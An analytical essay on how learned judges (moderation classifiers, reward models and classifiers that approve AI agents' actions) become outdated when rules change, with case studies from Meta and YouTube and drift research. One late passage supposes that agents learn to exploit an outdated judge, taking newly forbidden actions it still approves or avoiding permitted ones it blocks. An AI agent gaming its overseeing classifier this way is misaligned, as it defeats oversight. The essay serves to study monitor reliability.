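# Keeping learned judges current when rules and norms change

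## What a learned judge is and how a change of rules makes it out of date

A learned judge is a model that engineers train or prompt to give the verdict that human overseers would give on a case. The overseers may be a platform's policy experts and senior reviewers, the raters an AI developer hires, or the engineers responsible for a software system. Their standard consists of their rules and how they apply them. The judge copies this standard as it stood when the overseers labelled the training cases. If they later change the rules or interpret them differently, the judge stays the same, and some of its verdicts become stale judgments, which were right under the earlier standard but are wrong under the current one.

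Machine-learning researchers call the wider phenomenon concept drift, in which the output a model should give for a particular input changes over time. Lawyers have dealt with it for longer, in statutes and precedents that remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply.

### Why organisations build learned judges

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes applying the company's rules to billions of pieces of content, far more than any staff could read. Meta also found that its reviewers often spent too long on posts that were harmless or only mildly bad, and that many of their decisions did little to improve the technology. Language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at the company, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

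*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional way to make a judge for content moderation. Policy experts write guidelines, and human annotators use them to label posts. Engineers then train a model on the labelled posts by adjusting its internal parameters (the weights) until its outputs match the labels. The trained model doesn't receive the written guidelines when it judges a post. It has the rules only in its weights, which makes it a fixed-rule judge, whereas a policy-conditioned judge receives the written rules with each case.

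Language models also learn from learned judges. People cannot score every answer that a language model produces during training, so raters compare a sample of answers in pairs, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high r. Suppose the raters' instructions at first favoured answers that end with advice to see a doctor, and the developer later decides that such advice is clutter. The old reward model still scores those answers higher, so a language model trained on its scores learns to keep adding the advice.

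A newer use of learned judges is to approve what AI agents do. An agent here is a language model that runs commands, edits files or sends messages on a user's behalf. The cautious approach is to ask the user before each risky step, but users tire of being asked. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's post about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures come from a company with a product to promote, and testers in a mock environment had less to lose than developers working on their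 own code. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people gradually stop paying attention.

Some users had already built their own substitute. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose prototype automatically approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* works from written criteria, with more than twenty default rules on what to block, rather than from a record of users' clicks. A model that copied the testers faithfully would let through about 86% of the dangerous commands. It therefore makes sense to count only the decisions of people who are paying attention as the overseers' decisions.

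### Real drift and virtual drift

Write X for a case (a post, a pair of answers, a proposed command) and Y for the right verdict on it. The cases and verdicts at time t follow a joint distribution with two factors:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), describes which cases arrive. The second, P(Y|X), gives the probability of each verdict for a given case. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same.

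*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates real drift with a reader of property news who is looking for a house to live in, buys one, and starts planning holidays. The portal publishes the same mix of articles as before, but articles about holiday homes are now relevant to this reader instead of those about dwelling houses. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a weather model trained on autumn data that begins to receive winter data. The inputs are unfamiliar, but any given set of readings still corresponds to the same weather.

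The type of drift affects what to do with old training data. If the drift is virtual, every old label is still correct, but the model has too few examples of the cases now arriving. Real drift makes some of the old labels wrong, so collecting more labels by the old standard only reinforces the error.

A change of rules can cause real drift without changing P(X). *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from LinkedIn, gives the example of a commercial spam policy. In the first version, promoting investment in cryptocurrency counts as spam and advertising prescription drugs or supplements does not. The update swaps these two rulings. Selling human organs and promoting cannabis count as spam in both versions. If users post the same things after the update as before, P(X) stays the same, but the correct verdict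 reverses for two kinds of advertisement.

Those advertisements are the changed cases, the cases on which the old and the new standard give different verdicts. If s_old(x) and s_new(x) are the two verdicts on a case x, the changed cases form the set

C = {x : s_old(x) ≠ s_new(x)}

and the immediate damage to a judge depends on P(C), the share of arriving cases that fall into this set. The length of the edit is a poor guide to it. One altered word about a common kind of post can matter more than a new chapter about a rare one.

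Mullick and colleagues note that a team has no direct way to reuse a conventional classifier after a policy update. The team must label data again under the new policy and develop a new model, and users have less protection in the meantime. Palla and colleagues add that relabeling existing data is often impractical.

Pure real drift seldom lasts long. Once a platform permits advertisements for cryptocurrency, more people will presumably post them, so P(X) changes too. Khan and Sadaoui call this combination mixed drift.

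### Three sources of change

The easiest change to handle is a dated edit to a written rule. On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote the hate-speech section of its rules. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, recorded the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct" and added several explicit permissions, including one for allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. The change was abrupt, Meta spoke about it publicly, and the company's own log marks the additions and deletions. But as The Independent pointed out, the public document only summarises the far more detailed rules that moderators apply, which Meta usually keeps secret. Anyone who listed the changed cases from the public log alone could easily get some of them wrong.

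A new reading of a rule leaves less of a record than an edit to its text. YouTube has long kept up some videos that break its rules if they have enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic merit. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the company widened these exceptions in December 2024. Until then, moderators removed a "public interest" video if a quarter of it broke the rules; from 18 December, half of it could break them. A 40-minute political discussion with 15 offending minutes (37.5%) would have met the threshold for removal on 17 December but not the next day. The change was as abrupt as an edit to the text, but YouTube announced it only to its moderators, in training material that the public learned about from reporters some six months later.

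The text arguably did change, since the moderators got new instructions, but someone who builds a judge from the published rules would not see the new reading. Part of it would be hard to pin down even with the training material. An engineer can use the move from a quarter to a half to work out which videos are changed cases, but cannot calculate them from the instruction to lean against restriction when "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk". Readings can also shift without any written instruction, when reviewers settle into a new habit one case at a time.

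Social norms change without anyone deciding that they should. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) surveys the public about offensive language to help keep its decisions in line with current attitudes. The late-2025 survey behind BSA's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) found that tolerance of strong language had dipped since 2021, partly reversing a long trend towards greater tolerance. Nobody announced this change or recorded when it happened, and two surveys four years apart can't show whether it was steady or happened in a single year. Updating a judge by extrapolation is also risky, because anyone who projected the earlier trend forward from 2021 would have moved the judge in the wrong direction.

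This kind of shift changes P(Y|X) gradually. Overseers disagree about many cases, and the right verdict is the one most of them would give. If the share who would allow a certain joke falls from 60% to 40% over several years, the joke becomes a changed case on the day the share drops below 50%, although no visible event marks that day.

Even when a rule changes on a set date, the labels people produce can change gradually. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define gradual drift as a period in which samples come from both the old and the new distribution, with different probabilities. This fairly describes a review team in the weeks after an edit, when some members have absorbed it and others have not. Meta, in *How enforcement technology works* (2022), gives the evolution of its policies as one reason that training both its technology and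 its review teams is gradual.

### Why the judge's confidence does not fall

A fixed-rule judge computes its verdict from the case and its weights, and a change of rules alters neither. A typical classifier computes a probability for each verdict and applies a threshold to reach a decision. Training pulls each probability towards the frequency of that verdict among similar labelled cases. If overseers marked 99 of every 100 cryptocurrency advertisements as spam, a well-trained judge gives a new one a spam score of about 0.99. If the policy then changes so that these advertisements no longer count as spam, the judge still gives the same score, although the chance that an overseer would call the advertisement spam is now close to zero. The score is still a sound estimate of P_old(Y|X), the probability of a verdict under the old rules, but overseers now apply the new ones. This follows from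 how the score is produced, but how close a particular model gets to 0.99 has to be measured.

Some of the cases a rule change affects are ones the judge was already unsure about, for instance when overseers rewrite a rule because reviewers kept disagreeing about it. But when an edit reverses a clear rule, the affected cases are among those with the most consistent old labels, where the judge is most confident.

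Organisations often use a model's confidence to decide which cases people review, which makes outdated judgments harder to catch. Meta explains that a new enforcement model may at first have low confidence about whether a post breaks the rules; review teams can then make the final call, and the model learns from their decisions. But an outdated judgment with a confidence score of 0.99 never enters a queue for uncertain cases, so reviewers do not correct it, and the next round of training data contains no correction for the model to learn from.

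Monitoring all the scores together does not help either. If neither the distribution of inputs, P(X), nor the judge's weights have changed, the distribution of scores cannot change, so the average confidence, the share of cases blocked and the share referred to a person all stay the same. This is what Gama and colleagues' remark that real drift is not visible from the input distribution means in practice. Hinder and colleagues likewise consider only virtual drift when there are no labels. Detecting real drift therefore requires fresh human verdicts, which drift detectors that monitor a judge's error rate also need.

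### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a month, and a fixed-rule judge approves or blocks each one. The judge agrees with the overseers on 96% of the actions and gets the other 4,000 wrong. Then the overseers change a rule, which reverses the right verdict on 3% of the actions, all of which the judge used to get right. The mix of actions and the judge's verdicts stay the same.

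| Actions per month | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cases, judge right | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| Unchanged cases, judge wrong | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Changed cases, judge right | 3,000 | 0 |
| Changed cases, judge wrong | 0 | 3,000 |
| Overall agreement with overseers | 96% | 93% |

Overall agreement drops by three percentage points, which a team might take for noise in a small sample. Agreement on the changed cases drops from 100% to 0%, and stale judgments make up 3,000 of the judge's 7,000 errors, or about 43%.

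The assumption that the judge had every changed case right keeps the sums simple and is slightly pessimistic. With only two possible verdicts, a changed case that the judge used to get wrong becomes right by accident, so in general

new agreement = old agreement − P(changed and formerly right) + P(changed and formerly wrong)

If the judge had also made its usual 4% of errors on the changed cases, 2,880 right verdicts would have become wrong and 120 wrong ones would have become right, for an agreement of 93.24%. The agreement figure is also the same whether the overseers tightened or loosened the rule, although letting through 3,000 forbidden actions is a very different problem from blocking 3,000 permitted ones.

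## Errors after rules are tightened and after they are loosened

An outdated judge makes opposite errors depending on which way the rules have moved. Assume for simplicity that it reproduces the old standard perfectly.

| | Current standard allows | Current standard forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Judge allows, as the old standard did | Right | Under-enforcement, after a tightening |
| Judge blocks, as the old standard did | Over-enforcement, after a loosening | Right |

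The changed cases therefore divide into tightened cases, C_T, and loosened cases, C_L. If the outdated judge blocks a share B of all arriving cases, an up-to-date judge would block

B + P(C_T) − P(C_L)

Only the difference between the two kinds of error affects the total number of blocks. The LinkedIn update that permits promoting cryptocurrency and forbids advertising prescription drugs could leave the correct number of blocks almost unchanged, and a manager who compared the judge's total with the expected one would see nothing wrong.

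In this example, the same company's agents propose 100,000 actions a month, and the judge blocks 10,000 of them. The figures below exclude the judge's ordinary errors. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, and recall is the share of forbidden actions that the judge blocks.

| Change of rules | Wrong approvals | Wrong blocks | Blocks made | Blocks needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
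| 3,000 actions tightened | 3,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 100% | 77% |
| 3,000 actions loosened | 0 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 100% |
| 1,500 of each | 1,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 85% | 85% |

Precision does not fall after rules are tightened, so a company that tracks only precision would give a perfect score to a judge that misses 3,000 forbidden actions a month.

Enforcement totals can also rise because of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) gives 16.7 million actions against terrorist content on Facebook, up from 13.5 million in the previous quarter. The increase came from harmless videos mistakenly added to the company's banks of known terrorist material, which its systems use to find and remove copies. Meta eventually restored the videos. Until it explained the figure, readers could have mistaken the rise for stricter enforcement.

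### Who notices each error

Someone whose post is removed usually finds out, has a reason to object and can often appeal. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta accepts appeals except where there are extreme safety concerns, and it also restores posts when its own checks find an error. When an action is wrongly approved, the person who took it gets what they wanted, and anyone it harms may never see it or may not know that the rules now forbid it. Reviewers seldom look at the case again, because an approval normally closes it.

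Suppose, using invented rates, that people appeal 40% of wrong blocks and report 2% of wrong approvals. After the loosening, 3,000 wrong blocks produce 1,200 appeals a month. After the tightening, 3,000 wrong approvals produce 60 reports a month, or two a day. Someone who read all 60 together might well see the pattern, but when they arrive two a day, mixed with mistaken reports, reviewers can easily close them one at a time without seeing it.

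Appeals are also an imperfect signal. If people also appeal 10% of the 7,000 blocks that are still right, the company gets another 700 appeals, and only 63% of the total deserve to succeed. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) warns against comparing a quarter's appeals directly with the posts restored in the same quarter, since users may have appealed some of those posts the quarter before. Around a rule change, the restored posts may also include some that the judge correctly removed under the earlier rules.

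Even 40% may be too high for a loosening that few people have heard about. Meta lets some users clear a first minor violation by completing a short course on its policies. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), nearly half of respondents had not known the rule they broke. People who don't know a rule are unlikely to know that the company has relaxed it. YouTube told only its moderators when it widened its public-interest exceptions in December 2024, so uploaders could not cite the new threshold in an appeal.

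Whether people notice an error depends on whether the person it harms sees the verdict, so wrong blocks can be harder to notice than wrong approvals. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, use the example of a spam filter. Messages marked as spam go to a folder that the recipient seldom checks, so wrong blocks stay hidden, while spam that reaches the inbox annoys someone who can report it. A filter that still applies the old rules therefore makes hidden errors after the rules are loosened and visible ones after they are tightened.

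### Selective labels and one-sided feedback

When decisions determine which errors come to light, the known errors are not a random sample of all errors. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, examines this in bail hearings, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if it releases the defendant. Let X be the facts on file, Z whatever the court can see that the file leaves out, D the decision (1 for release) and Y the outcome. The data contain Y only where D = 1, so a model trained on them estimates

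P(Y | X, D = 1)

but to use the model on every defendant one needs P(Y | X). The two differ if Z influences the court's decision and also helps to predict the outcome. A nervous defendant with a clean file may stay in jail, for example, which leaves the calmer ones to represent everyone with a clean file.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. If cases are assigned more or less at random, the most lenient decision-maker releases many defendants whom a stricter colleague would have detained. Researchers rank those released defendants by the risk that the model predicts and drop the riskiest until the release rate matches the stricter colleague's. They then compare how many of the rest fail to return to court with how many of the stricter colleague's releases do. The method needs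 a lenient decision-maker, so it can't be used for a kind of post that every reviewer blocked under the old rule, because there are no approved posts of that kind to examine.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes another repair, which is to add training data for cases where experts decide consistently, so that the model learns what people already seem to know. This is reasonable if the consistency comes from expertise, but it would backfire after a rule change. If reviewers blocked every cryptocurrency advertisement because a since-repealed rule required it, the added data would teach the judge the old rule again.

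A company can get the labels missing from a learned judge's data by paying for random audits, because an overseer can rule on any action, including one the judge approved months ago. Audits can't supply a bail model's missing labels, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a related problem in *Apple tasting* (2000). A sorter who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it learns nothing about the apples thrown away untasted. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe the problem as a game of T rounds. In round t, the learner sees a case x_t and predicts a label ŷ_t of 0 or 1. It makes a mistake if ŷ_t differs from the true label y_t, but it sees y_t only if it predicted 1.

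Helmbold, Littlestone and Long showed how to adapt a learner built for full feedback to this game. If the original makes at most M₊ false positives (predicting 1 when the truth is 0) and M₋ false negatives, the adapted learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

The second term reflects a trade-off in how often the learner overrides an intended 0 to see the label. If it overrides each one with probability p, it makes at most pT needless mistakes over T rounds. But each false negative that the original learner would have corrected at once now recurs about 1/p times before an override reveals it, which adds about M₋/p mistakes. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). With T = 100,000 and M₊ = M₋ = 10, the best p is 1%, and the bound on mistakes rises from 20 with full feedback to 2,010.

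For a judge whose errors surface through appeals, predicting 1 means blocking, and two examples from Raman and colleagues then behave like a loosening and a tightening of the rules. In the first, an unlimited range of kinds of action is forbidden until the overseers permit exactly one, without telling the judge which. The judge keeps blocking until a wrong block reveals the exception, so it makes at most one mistake. In the second, everything is permitted until the overseers forbid one unknown kind. Approvals bring no feedback, and even the best learner's expected mistakes grow in proportion to √T. With full feedback, the two problems are equally hard by the standard measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is 1 for both.

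These results assume better feedback than appeals provide. The learner gets a correct label after every block, but the company's users appeal only 40% of wrong blocks, and a reviewer may decide an appeal wrongly. The results also assume that the learner updates after each label, whereas a fixed-rule judge doesn't update until someone retrains it.

The learner can also choose its overrides without randomness. Chase and Mehalel's method counts, for each candidate rule, the cases that the rule would have marked 1 but the learner marked 0. When the candidate rules that predict 1 on a new case have enough such cases in total, the learner predicts 1 and finds out whether they were right. For a problem of given difficulty, the guaranteed limit on mistakes grows with √(T log T) instead of √T. A moderation team could similarly test a suspected new prohibition after enough matching posts have gone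 through unexamined.

Retraining a judge on whatever feedback arrives can make it worse. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that one-sided feedback can cripple learners that adjust only after mistakes, such as the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. If a judge is corrected only when it wrongly blocks something, every correction pushes it towards approval. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, studies a learner that receives feedback only when it abstains, which corresponds to a judge that refers only its doubtful cases to people.

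### Whether loosening is the safer case

On this evidence, it seems safer for a judge to be slow to learn that a rule has been loosened than that one has been tightened. When a judge wrongly blocks something that a loosened rule now allows, the people affected can object, and the company can usually lift the block. But the company may have no way to recover files that an agent deleted because the judge approved it under an old, looser rule. This argument holds only if appeals reach someone who knows the new rule.

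If the same outdated judge decides the appeals, it reaches the same verdicts because its weights haven't changed, and the company records all 1,200 appealed blocks as upheld. If people decide one appeal in five and the judge decides the rest, people find 240 of the 3,000 errors. The upheld blocks may do further damage if engineers use them as training labels.

Users also stop trying once they learn that their attempts fail. If this removes a fifth of the remaining wrongly blocked attempts each month, then after six months the 3,000 wrong blocks fall to about 790 and the 1,200 appeals to about 315. A chart of appeals would show steady improvement even though nobody had corrected anything.

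AI agents may give up more completely than people, and they can't appeal unless someone has built a way for them to do so. An agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks, and gets nothing when the judge blocks it, learns to choose actions the judge allows. Suppose it stops proposing any of the 3,000 newly permitted actions and proposes nothing in their place. The judge now rules on 97,000 actions and gets 93,000 right, so its agreement with the overseers rises from 93% back to 95.9%. The judge is as outdated as before, but error counts don't include the work that the agent no longer attempts.

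Training has the opposite effect after rules are tightened. The judge still approves actions that the overseers now forbid. If those actions help the agent finish its tasks, the agent will probably learn to take them more often, which increases under-enforcement.

Both predictions are inferred from how training works, and only measurement would show how quickly either effect appears. The nearest formal treatment is *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023), in which people strategically change what they submit, as loan and job applicants do, and the decision-maker gets feedback only after positive decisions. The paper studies how well a decision-maker can learn under these conditions, but it does not measure what agents learn to avoid.

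Errors are therefore easier to notice in the first weeks after rules are loosened, as long as people who know the current rules decide the appeals. How much harm these errors do depends on what the judge blocks. Refusing to let an agent install an urgent security update could do more harm than many wrong approvals.

### Meta's loosening in 2025

The best-documented recent loosening is Meta's in January 2025. When it rewrote its hate-speech rules, the company also announced that its automated searches for violations would focus on illegal and severe material. For lesser violations, it would rely more on users to report a problem first. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives mistaken removals as the reason. The company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one to two in every ten of those removals, excluding actions against large spam attacks,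 may have been mistakes.

Those mistakes came before Meta rewrote its rules in January, so a judge that hadn't caught up with the new rules could not have caused them. They were over-enforcement even by the standard of the time. Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers additional signals, raised the confidence required to remove a post, and in some cases required several layers of review.

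Meta said that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By August it put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the halving. A fall in the number of mistakes also may not mean that removals became more accurate. If a platform cuts its removals from 1,000,000 to 500,000 and 15% are wrong both times, mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000. Meta did remove much less in many policy areas. Engadget reported that removals of spam on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter, and that actions under the hateful-conduct policy fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. Appeals and restored posts also fell, as they would after either fewer removals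 or more accurate ones.

Precision avoids this objection because it is the share of all removals that were correct. Meta first published precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%. If the two figures cover comparable removals, Facebook's precision rose by anywhere from very little to about ten percentage points.

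Because precision does not measure under-enforcement, Meta uses prevalence, an estimate of how often violating content appears on the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*, published in February 2025, reported no meaningful effect of the January changes on prevalence. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content also rose.

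| Quarter | What Meta published about mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of December removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% |
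| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for late 2025, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest ones. The early rise was small, but reported prevalence roughly tripled over six quarters. Meta's explanation changed over that period. It attributed the first increase partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, and the second-quarter increase to those efforts alone. It attributed the third-quarter increase largely to new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples used for the estimate. It attributed the fall at the end of 2025 to adjusted detection technology, and the renewed rise in 2026 to "real world events".

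The third-quarter explanation makes the whole series harder to interpret. Measured prevalence can rise when reviewers start to label the same kind of post differently, even if users see no more violence than before, and this probably explains part of the tripling. Meta has also begun to use AI in measuring prevalence. If the measuring model and the enforcing model both applied an outdated rule, the prevalence figures would not show the under-enforcement that follows a tightening.

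The rules, the thresholds, the layers of review and the reliance on user reports all changed within a few months, so this evidence cannot cleanly show what loosening the rules does to a judge. The fall in hateful-conduct removals could come from posts that the new rules permit, violations that nobody reported, or posts that a classifier now scores just below the threshold, and the published totals do not separate these. The rewrite also changed what counts as a mistake, since removing a newly permitted post was correct in December but wrong in February. Similarly, prevalence under the looser rules leaves out posts that it used to include. An experiment that varied only the policy text given to a policy-conditioned judge would isolate the effect of the rules much better.

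Meta switched off some of its old judges and made others more cautious, so its figures reflect a correction for over-enforcement, not the effect of leaving old judges unchanged. Some decisions based on the old rules presumably remained in force, since by late 2025 Meta was reviewing old account bans to avoid enforcing policies that no longer existed.

### YouTube's tightening in 2019

In June 2019 YouTube tightened its hate-speech policy, banning videos that glorify Nazi ideology, deny events such as the Holocaust, or claim that one group is superior in order to justify discrimination. Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) said that enforcement would begin the same day, but that the systems would need time to ramp up and coverage would expand over several months. The company thus expected a period of under-enforcement.

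That September YouTube described how it was closing the gap. It had worked on the policy, training and tools for months before the launch, and it said machine detection would improve as its teams removed more videos under the new policy. TheWrap's *YouTube deletes 500 million comments in fight against hate speech* reported that YouTube removed more than 100,000 videos and 17,000 channels for hate speech in the quarter of the change, five times as many as in the quarter before.

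YouTube acknowledged that part of that jump came from older videos, comments and channels that the previous rules had permitted, so the jump overstates how quickly its systems learned to catch new uploads. The figures also include only what YouTube found, so removals could have risen fivefold whether the systems were catching nine in ten of the newly forbidden videos or one in ten. Meta could estimate its wrong removals by checking a sample of what it had removed, but YouTube would have had to check a sample of what it had left up to estimate its wrong approvals.

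## Evidence on how fast learned judgments go out of date

Neither Meta's nor YouTube's figures give the rate at which an unchanged judge loses accuracy. Researchers usually estimate it by training a model on cases from one period and testing it on labelled cases from a later one. Most of these studies concern abusive language and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

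All F1 scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Old models and newer posts

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's community managers check each comment before it appears, and they rejected about 6.5% of them. The managers' decisions are the labels, so a model trained on them is a learned judge. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and a control on an equally large sample from the whole period, then tested both on the last eight months.

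| Test month | F1, trained on first year | F1, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 9.9 |

The older classifier's F1 fell 18.2 points, but the control's fell 12.1 points on the same comments, so the later months were harder for both. The gap between them widened by only 6.1 points. That probably understates the effect of age, since two-thirds of the control's training comments also came from before the test period. But F1 depends on the mix of acceptable and abusive comments as well as on the model, and the older classifier's average recall fell much less, from 66.1 to 60.5.

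Performance fell most sharply when the pandemic began. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the test comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those from March and April. These classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs in their training data and ignored any others.

Justen and colleagues also describe an Italian study by Florio and others, in which two models trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost 22.7 and 28.4 points within six months of tests in 2018 and 2019. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, put the study's losses at more than 10–15%, so the figure seems to depend on the comparison used.

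*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 large language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, mostly by asking each model, without examples, whether a post was hateful. GPT-4o performed best, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 76.2 for 2017 to 60.3 for 2022. The drop can't be ageing in the usual sense, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the test posts.

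Much of the fall in F1 seems to come from a change in the sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. A model that does this has an F1 on harmless posts of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 67.1 for 2017 and 82.8 for 2022 therefore imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 29%. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. If neither rate had changed, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped to about 63.5, a drop four-fifths as large as the one reported. The same calculation for mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline, gives almost identical error rates in the two years.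 These rates are reconstructed from published scores, but they suggest that the models' error rates changed much less than their F1 scores did.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. A model trained on another dataset, from 2020 to early 2023, had an F1 of 88.4 on tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on tweets from 2013. Most of the test tweets were therefore older than the model's training data, and the early tweets were hard for every model. Even a model trained on all ten years fell from 90.3 to 64.0. Comparing the two models helps to separate the effect of distance in time from the difficulty of the early tweets. The all-years model was about 1 point worse on average for 2020–2022 and about 9 points better for 2013–2015, so distance in time lowered the first model's score by roughly 11 points over some seven years.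 Part of that drop may reflect differences between the two datasets.

*DriftGuard* (2026) reports even smaller changes in a test on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The overall mix of text barely changed between periods, but the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points, and a measure of the risk of missing toxic comments rose by 0.0123.

### New words and new norms

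Most of these tests mix new vocabulary with new norms. Justen and colleagues mention that a newspaper's managers might raise the threshold for rejecting comments, which would be real drift, but they consider virtual drift more likely. Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't try to separate the two. Bokaei and colleagues kept the standard fixed by having three people label every tweet under a single guideline, so their study can only show the effects of language and topic.

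The direction of the loss gives some indication of its cause. If overseers reverse their verdict on a set of cases, a model trained on data from one side of the reversal will misjudge such cases in data from the other side, so performance should fall on both later and earlier data. Justen and colleagues split their comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 31 points on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so a model trained on recent comments has also been trained on the older words. The one-way loss fits that explanation and makes a large change in what the managers rejected unlikely.

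In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary alone by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning, so the right verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models changed theirs on more than 10%. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) reports that every model it compared did worse on Chinese posts containing new terms than on ordinary posts, and that more recently released models tended to do better.

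Old words can also acquire new meanings. Franzese and colleagues compiled 19 English words that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense, such as "snowflake", which is now also a political insult. A list of banned words handles these badly because most uses are harmless. If a judge misses the insult, more examples of the new usage, labelled under the old standard, would correct the error, since the overseers' view of insults hasn't changed.

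### Labelling the same items again

To isolate a change in judgment, one would keep the text fixed and have overseers label it again years later. Even then, some verdicts would differ by chance. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and two labels given to the same item under the same standard disagree at a rate d. If the standard then reverses a share c of the cases, and those cases are as noisy as the rest, the disagreement between old and new labels is

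D = d + c(1 − 2d)

If disagreement starts at 20%, reversing a tenth of all verdicts raises it only to 26%. Someone who knew only the 26% might conclude that a quarter of the verdicts had changed.

No known study relabels moderated posts years later. The closest evidence is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), in which people labelled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a large annotation task. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

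| Group | Same person, first and second round | Different people, first round | Different people, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.442 | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Experts | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Non-experts | 0.394 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

People agreed only slightly more with their own earlier labels than with one another. Agreement was low partly because the task was hard and had many possible labels. Some of the change between rounds may also be due to learning, which would make the second labels better.

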